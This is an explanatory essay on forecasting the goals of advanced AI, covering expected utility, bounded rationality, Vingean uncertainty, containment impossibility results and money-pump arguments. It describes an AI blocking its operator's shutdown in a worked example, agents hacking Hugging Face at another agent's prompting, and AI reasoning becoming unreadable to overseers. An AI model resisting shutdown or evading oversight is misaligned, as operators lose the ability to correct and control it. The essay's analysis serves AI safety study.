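# Predicting the Goals of Advanced AI Agents That Have Not Been Built

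## What it means to predict the goals of an agent that does not exist yet

Predicting the goals of an advanced AI before anyone has built it means saying what it will try to bring about. Philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters have published such predictions since at least the 2000s. Many of them concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that reasons far better than any human. Some people want governments to act before such a system exists. According to the mathematician Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a bill to ban superintelligence had reached the UK House of Commons by September 2026, and a second was on its way in the US Congress.

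Suppose a company trains a system on tasks that take weeks. Would that system want to keep running? This involves three separate questions. The question about goals is whether the system values its own continued operation, and why. The question about capability is whether it could notice that an operator was about to switch it off, and whether it could do anything about it. The question about behaviour is what it would actually do when the operator tried to switch it off.

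What a system wants, what it can do and what it does can easily differ. It might strongly want to keep running but have no means of doing so, or have the means and not care. It might also want to keep running and be able to, but still let the operator shut it down because another goal matters more to it. Predicting these things does not settle whether anybody should ban, delay or redesign the system, because that depends on the stakes as well as the odds.

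### Agents and goals

An agent is a system that operates independently in pursuit of a goal. Levine treats agency as a matter of degree, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature, to a chess engine that plans many moves ahead towards checkmate, to a human who picks goals, revises them and sticks with them for years. People use the word "goal" for two different things.

Sometimes a system's goal means something inside the system. If a system works by comparing possible plans, it must have some standard that makes one plan score better than another, and that standard is its goal. At other times a system's goal means a pattern in what the system does. The classic account of goals as patterns is in *True Believers*, by the philosopher Dennett (1981). In his method, the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place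 in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything this method predicts well as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

In chess, for example, an opponent predicts a computer's next move by asking which moves would be good, rather than by working from the physics of its chips. The rules allow many moves in a typical position, but perhaps half a dozen have any merit. The stance may not identify the exact move, but it greatly narrows the possibilities.

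Dennett himself raises the objection that a lectern would count as an agent, because it behaves exactly as if it believed itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He answers that the stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. Likewise, a goal attributed to an AI predicts nothing if it could be fitted to any behaviour after the fact.

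The inner standard and the outward pattern can also disagree. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the example of a corporation with a lofty humanitarian mission. Inside the corporation, the mission statement and the code of conduct supply the official standard. Its behaviour often fits another description better: throw out the options that plainly conflict with the mission, then take whichever of the rest brings the most profit, power or brand value. Kokotajlo's forecasts are about the behavioural kind of goal, which seems the right choice if the worry is about what a system will do. (What the system tells people about its goals is something else again, and may match neither.)

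Dennett thought that a system's internal organization and its environment constrain each other more tightly as the system grows more complex. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it makes little sense to insist that it has beliefs about heat. If it could also see occupants shivering, knew some geography, and had to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, each addition would leave fewer other plausible interpretations of what its internal states are about.

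That helps once a system is there to watch. With an agent nobody has built, the predictor has no behaviour to fit and must fall back on the rule that the thing wants what it ought to want. For people, Dennett's starting list is survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Survival comes first, so the list answers the question about the week-long system with an immediate yes, and for a bad reason: the list describes evolved creatures. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, as Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out. Its one basic aim could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. (Bostrom's more general claim, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, is the orthogonality thesis.)

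A better argument that an agent would try to survive depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve another goal. Bostrom argues that an agent that puts no final value on survival may still have an instrumental reason to stay around, if its final goal lies some way in the future and its presence would make success more likely. Even then, it may not have a reason to preserve the particular program that is running. Software can copy itself exactly, so a system that wants a task finished might be willing to stop if another copy carries on.

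### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a numerical scale that says how strongly an agent prefers each possible outcome. Most options don't lead to one outcome for sure, so the agent needs some way of combining the numbers. The standard way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

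expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the outcomes, p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities, and u is the utility function. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest total, or behaves as if it did.

Invented numbers can make the earlier example of the system and its operator concrete. The system is halfway through a task when the operator moves to shut it down. The system values a finished task at 10 and an unfinished one at 0. It has an 80% chance of finishing if it blocks the shutdown, and if it complies, there is a 10% chance that someone else finishes the task.

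- Blocking: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Complying: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

So the first system blocks. A second system has the same capabilities and utilities, except that it loses 9 points whenever it defies an operator. For it, blocking is worth 8 − 9 = −1 and complying is still worth 1, so it complies. A third system has the first system's goal but is so poor at resisting that blocking gives it only a 5% chance of finishing the task. Blocking is then worth 0.5, so this system also complies.

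Of these last two systems, one defers to operators because it values deference and the other only because it lacks the ability to do otherwise, but an observer who saw only their compliance could not tell them apart. If the company later made both more competent, the second might unexpectedly stop deferring.

Only comparisons between utilities matter, because doubling every utility, or adding 50 to each, would leave every choice unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising some expected utility. Their theorem does not establish whether a real advanced agent would meet those conditions.

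### Limits on both sides

People don't maximise in the full sense because they can't meet the requirements. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Simon (1978) lists what the classical model requires of an agent: knowledge of all the alternatives, knowledge of the consequences of each (or the ability to compute them), certainty about how it values those consequences now and later, and a single measure for comparing them, however different they are.

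Simon called what they do instead bounded rationality, which *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines as rational choice that allows for the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. His early article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives an example from chess, where sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each side, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon tried a simple procedure on two positions, which was to look for clearly won positions and then check whether the opponent could avoid them. It left fewer than 100 lines to examine. In another of his examples, a person selling a house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing, which means stopping at an option that is good enough.

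Anyone trying to predict future AI is a bounded reasoner. Standard decision theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the statistician Leonard Savage found this odd because it would require a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Similarly, a forecaster who had a future agent's complete program might still be unable to work out how the agent would respond to a given situation, even though the program determines the response.

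The agent being predicted is bounded too. A superintelligence would have looser limits than a person, but it would still have limits. Levine notes that exact maximisation over all possible futures assumes unbounded computing power. These limits make prediction harder. Simon remarked that the classical theory is attractive because it lets people predict behaviour from their armchairs. They assume perfect rationality, describe the environment, and work out the behaviour from there. This doesn't work for a bounded agent. Two house-sellers who both want as much money as possible will behave differently if one accepts $15,000 and the other holds out for more. To predict a bounded agent, one has to know something about its shortcuts as well as its goals, and the shortcuts are hard to know when nobody has designed the system yet.

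### Being unsure within a model, between models and about all of them

*Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, by the economist Hansen (2013), separates three kinds of uncertainty that forecasts of AI goals tend to conflate. Suppose a forecaster has two models of the week-long system. In the first, training has taught the system to finish tasks almost regardless of the consequences, and it will block 30% of attempted shutdowns. In the second, training has taught it to please its operators, and it will block 1%.

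Even if the forecaster knows that the first model is right, she can't be certain whether the system will block tomorrow's shutdown. This is uncertainty inside a model, which economists call risk, and it can be expressed as a probability.

Now suppose she doesn't know which of the two models is right. This is model uncertainty, which Hansen calls ambiguity. She could give the models even odds and get 15.5%, but that figure is only as reliable as the even odds, which are hard to justify for a system nobody has built.

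The remaining possibility is that both models are wrong, which is called misspecification. For example, the system might finish tasks in familiar settings but do something else in strange ones, and block 60% of shutdowns overall. Any weighting of the forecaster's two models gives an answer between 1% and 30%, so weighing them more carefully can't fix the error.

A gambler facing an urn with an unknown mix of black and yellow balls is better off than someone predicting the goals of an agent that doesn't exist yet, because the gambler can list every possible mix. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) calls this a luxury that serious decisions about war, health or the economy don't generally offer. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) compares the correct model to the Arabian phoenix of an old libretto,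 which everyone says exists, though nobody knows where.

Such models may still be useful. All models simplify on purpose, and Hansen considers it specious to criticise one merely for being wrong. A simplification is a problem if it leaves out something essential to the question. A model of the week-long system can get its typing speed wrong without affecting predictions about shutdown, but ignoring the difference between familiar and strange settings could make those predictions wrong. People can test an existing system to find out which omissions matter, but they have to guess when the system hasn't been built.

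### Where the evidence comes from

An appendix to Kokotajlo's forecast lists three things a forecaster can draw on: formal models of powerful agents, such as expected utility maximisation; today's AI systems; and the powerful general agents that already exist, which are humans and their organisations. Kokotajlo recommends trying all three. They have rather different faults.

With a suitable utility function, expected utility maximisation can represent pretty much any behaviour, so by itself this formal model rules out very little. Kokotajlo thinks that using it still nudges people towards imagining agents with long-term goals and no principles, and agents that weigh their goals against each other in the same way everywhere. His counterexample is a corporation that in practice maximises profit but would turn to disaster relief if a disaster struck right in front of it. If it were always balancing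 the two goals, it would donate part of its profits to relief work around the world, and it doesn't.

Researchers can run experiments on existing AI systems, but the results are weaker evidence about later systems, and not only because those will be more capable. Kokotajlo thinks that an agent's goals may be stable only within a normal range of circumstances, and that a powerful system might follow consistent goals in situations like those of its training but act unpredictably, "yet still highly competently", in very different ones. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour under ordinary conditions mostly shows how a system behaves under those conditions, and a system powerful enough to worry people may well face conditions that no earlier system has met.

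Humans and organisations, by contrast, already are powerful and general, but they cover little of the range of possible minds. Bostrom observes that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as different as two people can be, are close neighbours in that range because their brains have nearly identical architecture. Analogies also depend a lot on who chooses them. Kokotajlo's forecast makes two reasonable comparisons, with opposite implications, about whether an AI that learns from scores will come to care about the scores themselves. At one point it says that nothing like this really happens with humans or human organisations, except perhaps drug addicts. Elsewhere it likens such an AI to an organisation obsessed with fairly short-term profit, power and brand, and suggests that this may describe most corporations.

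Of the three, the evidence from existing systems has grown the most since Kokotajlo wrote in April 2025, because there are now capable agents to study. According to Levine, their time horizon on software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that agents complete about half the time. It measures capability and doesn't show what goals the agents have, but behaviour with some bearing on goals is also appearing. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and they got that goal from another AI agent rather than from any human. Investigators could reconstruct what happened because the agents had written out their reasoning in readable text.

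Most of these predictions concern future systems, which developers may build by other methods. The system in Kokotajlo's scenario carries its reasoning forward as long strings of numbers that no human can read. Real models are already moving some way in that direction. Levine reports that the newer ones can do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down.

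## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

You can try to predict what someone will do by working out what you would do in their place, but this works badly when they reason better than you do. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

A chess player who regularly loses at her club cannot predict every move Deep Blue will make. If she could, she would play as well as Deep Blue, because in any position she could play the move she predicted it would make. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence.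 His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

The principle does not hold for a game like noughts and crosses, where a person can learn perfect play and a superintelligent opponent has no better moves to surprise her with. It also assumes that the predictor works without a machine. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that anyone could get Deep Blue's exact moves by running its program by hand on paper. That is true, but it would take far too long to be practical, and the moves would still come from the program rather than from the person's own judgment of chess.

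A predictor can also foresee a move without seeing that it is good. In the comments on *more on predicting agents*, a blog post that proposes measuring intelligence by the ability to predict other agents, one reader imagines Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict the other and still think their own way is better. So a person might predict a stronger rival and still lose because she wrongly trusts her own ideas more. The argument about Deep Blue shows only that a perfect predictor could play as well as Deep Blue by copying its moves. Unpredictability doesn't show intelligence either, since a random number generator is as unpredictable as anything.

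### Why the winner is easy to predict

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man, the one that looks best to Yudkowsky himself. He still expects Kasparov to win, and would be wrong if Kasparov drew or lost. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city may not know which way her friend will turn at the next junction but still be confident that he'll get her to the airport.

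Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal.

Suppose a club chess player writes down, for every position, how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. A programmer then builds a second machine that picks its moves at random according to her list. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against the random machine. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, whereas the same move from the random machine is probably just a bad one. Her forecast of the result depends on the fact that Deep Blue selects moves because they help it win, which her move-by-move forecasts leave out.

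One commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw nothing strange in being able to predict an outcome but not the steps that lead to it. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people turn up. Another commenter pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole, and asked whether that made gravity intelligent. The best reply, also in the comments, was that you can work out where a pinball will finish from the odds of each bounce, but to work out that Kasparov will win you need to know that he is trying to win, as well as the odds of each of his moves.

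### What chess supplies for free

Yudkowsky says that he can predict the outcome because he knows Kasparov's goal, and that the passenger has to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight. Deep Blue's programmers had even better grounds for prediction. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that they knew it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game. Chess also has fixed rules and a closed list of legal moves. Someone predicting a future AI has no such rules or list, and doesn't know the AI's goal or how it will choose its actions.

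Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if a predictor can't think of all the options it might use. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but, as Arbital notes, he knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Every game-playing program runs on hardware in the real world, though, even one that plays noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against a competent human. If the program could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, it would have more options than anyone thought. An agent could also surprise people in this way without being cleverer than they are overall, by searching for options where they don't look.

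If the predictor doesn't know the rules either, she may fail to recognise a good plan even when she sees it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood running river water over a surface, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

Extra options don't much weaken the forecast that a capable agent will achieve its goal. A driver who knows more roads is, if anything, more likely to reach the airport. But extra options make it harder to predict what success will look like. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example of Bostrom's in which a superintelligence is told to maximise happiness in the world and finds it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts. A forecaster who knew the exact wording of that goal, and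 expected the machine to succeed, could still have wrongly predicted a world full of happy people.

When the rules are open, the goal may also be unachievable. In chess, winning is always possible, at least against weaker players. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, stresses that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that it might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. Computational limits matter here as well as physical ones. It is therefore safer to predict that a chess engine will reach its goal than that an agent with planet-wide goals will.

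### When the goal is uncertain

Removing the known goal does the most damage, and a little probability shows how much. If the predictor is unsure what the agent wants, her forecast should be:

P(outcome) = Σ P(goal) × P(outcome | goal)

To estimate the probability of an outcome, the predictor takes each goal the agent might have, multiplies the probability that the agent has that goal by the probability that the outcome would follow if it did, then adds the results. The agent's capability affects only the second probability.

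Suppose there are three targets, A, B and C, and an agent is aiming at one of them. It will hit exactly one. A weak agent hits its own target 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. A strong agent hits its own target 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. The probability that the agent hits A is then:

| What the predictor believes about the goal | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
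| It is certainly A | 40% | 98% |
| 60% A, 20% B, 20% C | 36% | 59% |
| All three equally likely | 33% | 33% |

More capability makes the predictor much more confident if she knows the goal, but it makes no difference if she thinks the three goals are equally likely. The strong agent's figure in the bottom row is ⅓ × 98% + ⅓ × 1% + ⅓ × 1%, or one third, the same as the weak agent's. In the middle row, the strong agent's figure is close to 60%, her probability that A was the goal, because when an agent almost always achieves its goal, she is as uncertain about the outcome as she is about the goal.

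Greater capability would help the predictor identify an agent's goal after the agent had acted. If she started with equal odds on each goal and then saw the strong agent achieve A, she could be 98% sure that A had been its goal, compared with 40% for the weak agent. This evidence comes too late to be of much use to anyone deciding whether to build the agent.

Under the formula, a predictor who doesn't know the goal can be confident only about outcomes that are likely under all of the goals. Perhaps an agent would need fuel whichever target it was aiming at. The example also makes the predictor's task easier by assuming a complete list of targets, when the true goal of an agent nobody has built might be one that nobody has thought of.

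Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, address this question in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They couldn't predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a modern chess engine, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They write that the smarter AIs are, the easier it is to predict that they will "reach whatever destination they were steering toward". Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing against the view that people can know nothing at all about minds better than their own, and they seem clearly right to reject it.

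The chess argument supports only the claim that if a very capable agent aims at A, it will probably get A. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence *will* bring about A has also assumed something about P(goal), and neither Stockfish nor Kasparov is evidence for that assumption. In chess, the rules set the goal. For an AI trained to do many things, even watching it at work may not reveal its goal, because, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows, two different internal models can fit the same observations and lead to different decisions in a new situation. Claims about what superintelligence will do therefore need a separate argument about what it will want, which evidence of its capability can't provide.

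### What the predictor cannot work out

The club player knows all the rules of chess, and the rules determine which positions are winning. She is still unsure which ones are, because she can't follow the consequences far enough. *Logical Induction* (2016) separates this logical uncertainty, about what a known computation will output, from uncertainty about the physical world.

Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts, which is why betting on a digit of π bothered Savage. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as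 probable as the first. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%.

Their partial solution treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A reasoner counts as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Such a reasoner has to learn patterns in mathematics before anyone proves them, because otherwise a trader who noticed a pattern could make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard.

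The probabilities that logical induction assigns become fully consistent only after infinite time, and there is probably no neat way around that. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) looked for consistent probabilities over a language rich enough for arithmetic, and found that several natural proposals yield probabilities no computer could calculate, even under weaker requirements. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that logical induction puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computing it needs. A forecaster of AI who can't work out everything her assumptions imply therefore can't calculate how far off she is, and her forecast could change a lot after a week of thinking, even without new evidence.

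An AI that designs a better successor would be in the same position. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Soares, points out that such an AI must reason about its successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximisation fails to capture this kind of reasoning. They instead study agents that rely on formal proofs about their successors, but they doubt that any real agent would work entirely that way.

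### When the agent predicts the predictor

So far the agent has ignored the person predicting it. A new problem arises if it can also model her. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of two rock-paper-scissors players who both want to win and can each predict the other better than chance. If one player predicts rock, she plays paper, but her opponent predicts that and plays scissors, and so on. If each tries to simulate the other in full, neither simulation ever finishes.

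Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a precise version of the problem. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, another program can run the predictor on the string so far and output the opposite digit, so the predictor is always wrong. If the predictor uses randomness, the other program can work out which digit it is less likely to predict and output that, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

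The contrary program is still predictable, because any string that a program can generate has some successful predictor, such as a copy of that program. A predictor can also be simpler than the thing it predicts. Legg's example is a string that begins with an enormous random block and then consists of zeros forever, which the rule "always guess 0" eventually gets right. The contrary program defeats a particular predictor because it has access to that predictor.

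*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that agents who expect a system to predict them may adapt to the prediction. A future AI could read a published forecast of its behaviour and act differently. How much this matters for AI forecasts depends on whether the AI has access to the forecast and a reason to depart from it, and whether it has such a reason depends on its goals.

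In theory, mutual prediction can be made consistent. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query the device. Suppose a program queries whether it is likely to output 1, then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. The oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random, half the time each way, so that the program outputs 1 half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to give players beliefs that assign at least some probability to what their opponents will actually do. However, the oracle is far from usable by a forecaster because it is only limit-computable. A program can approach its answers by revising earlier guesses, but in general it can't determine when the guesses no longer need revision.

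### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Alfonseca and colleagues try to settle the matter with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose we add an instruction to any program that makes it harm humans as soon as it has finished. The combined program harms humans if and only if the original program stops. A perfect harm-detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so none can exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

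The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single procedure that works on *every* program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which anyone can predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the general result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, and that this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

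In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem and show how to build exceptions. They start with a model that always finishes its computation and pass each output through a judge that replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The combined system provably never produces an output the judge rejects, but the hard part is writing the judge.

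Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can determine whether a general AI will remain safe after it modifies itself. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a safety certificate. This goes further than the proof, which applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and so rules out only an algorithm that works for every system. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving properties of a particular system, such as one that rewrites its planning routine every night but sends every output through a filter it cannot alter.

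Prediction is still difficult in practice. CSER itself warns that complicated programs can have consequences that nobody intended or foresaw. A proof about a program's behavior also requires a specific program to analyze, and "a superintelligence" describes an enormous number of possible programs with different goals. A proof about one of them need not hold for the one that somebody eventually builds.

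## Whether an advanced agent would maximise expected utility

Many predictions about advanced AI treat it as an expected utility maximiser. The usual defence is that any other kind of agent can be exploited. If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, a trader can offer it a series of swaps that it accepts willingly but that leave it with less than it had at the start. A highly capable AI would presumably avoid this, so it should act as if it were maximising expected utility.

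The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it. It is attractive because it seems to predict something about an AI's behaviour without any knowledge of how people will build it. The philosopher Adam Bales has reconstructed the argument and thinks that it fails. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of Bales's paper, divides it into three claims, which Bales calls exploitability, avoidance and informativeness:

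- Exploitability: a trader could lead any agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser into a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: nobody will be able to do this to advanced AI.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI acts like a maximiser helps to predict what it will do.

### The axioms and the money pump

The link between trades and utility is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which covers any agent whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

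- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were high enough, and would keep B if the chance of A were low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is.

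For the argument to work, there has to be a way of exploiting an agent that breaks any one of these.

Transitivity is the easiest axiom to defend. Suppose an agent has an apple and $10. It prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and it will pay $1 each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. In what is called a money pump, a trader sells it the banana, then the carrot, then the apple, leaving it with the apple it started with and $7. Two more rounds leave it with the apple and $1.

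There is a pump for independence too. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. It holds a ticket that pays A on heads and C on tails, and it gives the trader $1 to change the A to a B. If the coin lands tails, it gets C, as it would have done with the old ticket. If the coin lands heads, it gets B, and pays another $1 to swap B for A. Either way it ends up with what the old ticket would have given it, and is $1 or $2 poorer. (An agent that saw the whole series coming could refuse the first trade, so a pump for far-sighted agents has to be more elaborate.)

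### The gap at continuity

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that considers one outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Bales's example is an AI that promotes wellbeing and regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, and the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Each payment gets the AI a lower risk, so it has no guaranteed loss, though paying may look foolish.

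Bales calls this quasi-exploitability and, according to Harris, sees no strong reason to expect AI to avoid it. A swindler may not even be able to profit from it. If one demanded £100 to prevent infinite suffering, the AI would still have to weigh paying a probable liar against other uses of the money.

It would also be hard to detect an agent violating the continuity axiom. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which develops ways of testing language models against axioms like these, notes that continuity conditions rule nothing out when there are finitely many options. One could therefore drop continuity and use a formal model in which some concerns always outrank others, or keep it as a convenient simplification. Both choices are reasonable, but neither is enough to support the original argument.

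### Thornley's objection to completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a different axiom. An agent might have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between ten apples and a crate of oranges would prefer eleven apples to the crate, but an agent that has no way of comparing them would still have no preference.

This agent seems vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. It has no reason to refuse to swap its ten apples for the oranges, or to then swap the oranges for nine apples, but after both trades it has lost an apple. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down ten apples when it took the oranges, so it refuses nine. This policy lets the agent avoid the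 loss even though it still can't compare apples with oranges.

Bales replies that Thornley is asking whether an AI would really decide by maximising expected utility, while he wants to model its behaviour. He suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness does work for that purpose. The example gives some support to this, because an agent that gives up ten apples for the oranges and then refuses nine apples behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that values the oranges at ten apples or more.

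An agent with gaps in its preferences can also miss out on gains. Suppose it can't weigh apples against oranges, and a coin toss decides which of two deals it will be offered: lose one apple and gain three oranges, or lose one orange and gain three apples. If it refuses any deal that trades one fruit for the other, it gains nothing. If it commits to accepting whichever deal comes up, it gains one apple and one orange on average. So an agent under pressure to do well has a reason to act as if it had an exchange rate between the two. But it could make this commitment because it expects to end up with more of both fruits, without settling how to compare them in other cases.

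This matters for predictions about shutdown. An agent with no preference between running for longer and stopping early has no reason to give anything up to keep running, so Thornley has proposed building agents with preference gaps of this kind. The proposal would fail if every competent agent had to have complete preferences. Thornley's policy suggests that competent agents don't need them, at least to avoid money pumps.

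### Whether competition removes exploitable preferences

The case for expecting advanced agents to avoid exploitable preferences is that developers will work hard to make AI competent, customers will choose the systems that perform best, and AI will help to improve later versions. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these pressures should reduce them. Bales accepts that the pressures would have some effect, but doubts that they would remove such preferences completely.

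Companies face strong competition too, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board of three is choosing between three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so its preferences are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. In theory a rival could money-pump the board by charging it for each swap around this cycle. Companies still use voting, presumably because this hardly ever happens or because voting has other advantages. Harris adds that animals tend to choose more consistently than humans, so greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring greater consistency.

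Someone could exploit an AI in this way only if they knew its preferences, wanted to take advantage of them and had the right goods to offer. An AI with circular preferences about rare minerals is at little risk from people who own none. An AI that no money pump could exploit would still be vulnerable to fraud, threats and people who know more about the stock market, so its developers might protect it better by teaching it finance than by removing circular preferences.

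An AI might even have a reason to leave the flaw in its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It could break the circle by building a successor that prefers A to C, but that successor would pay to exchange C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

Modelling an AI as an expected utility maximiser may be useful even if the AI isn't perfectly consistent. A comment under *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a forum post about Bales's paper, suggests that an observer who can't exploit an AI may do best to model it this way, even if it is "some complicated, flawed process". A poor chess player, for example, may have no better way to predict an above-average player's moves than to expect high-scoring ones. This seems right, but the chess player knows how to score moves. The commenter admits the argument is a little circular, because the observer needs a scoring rule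 before she can tell whether the AI is exploitable.

### The cost of exact maximisation

Maximising expected utility over fine-grained descriptions of the world is computationally intractable in general, though shortcuts help with some problems. If an agent describes the world with 30 yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion possible states, and to calculate an expected utility directly it must weigh all of them for every option. With 300 facts there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

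Even an agent that only acted *as if* it maximised expected utility would have to solve the intractable problem somehow, because it would always have to make the right choice, whatever was going on inside it.

A real agent could maximise expected utility exactly over a simpler description of the world, but it would make mistakes when the missing details mattered. Or it could keep the details and approximate the calculation. Both agents would still resemble the ideal. In two other models, the agent doesn't aim for perfect choices, and its limits are part of the problem it has to solve.

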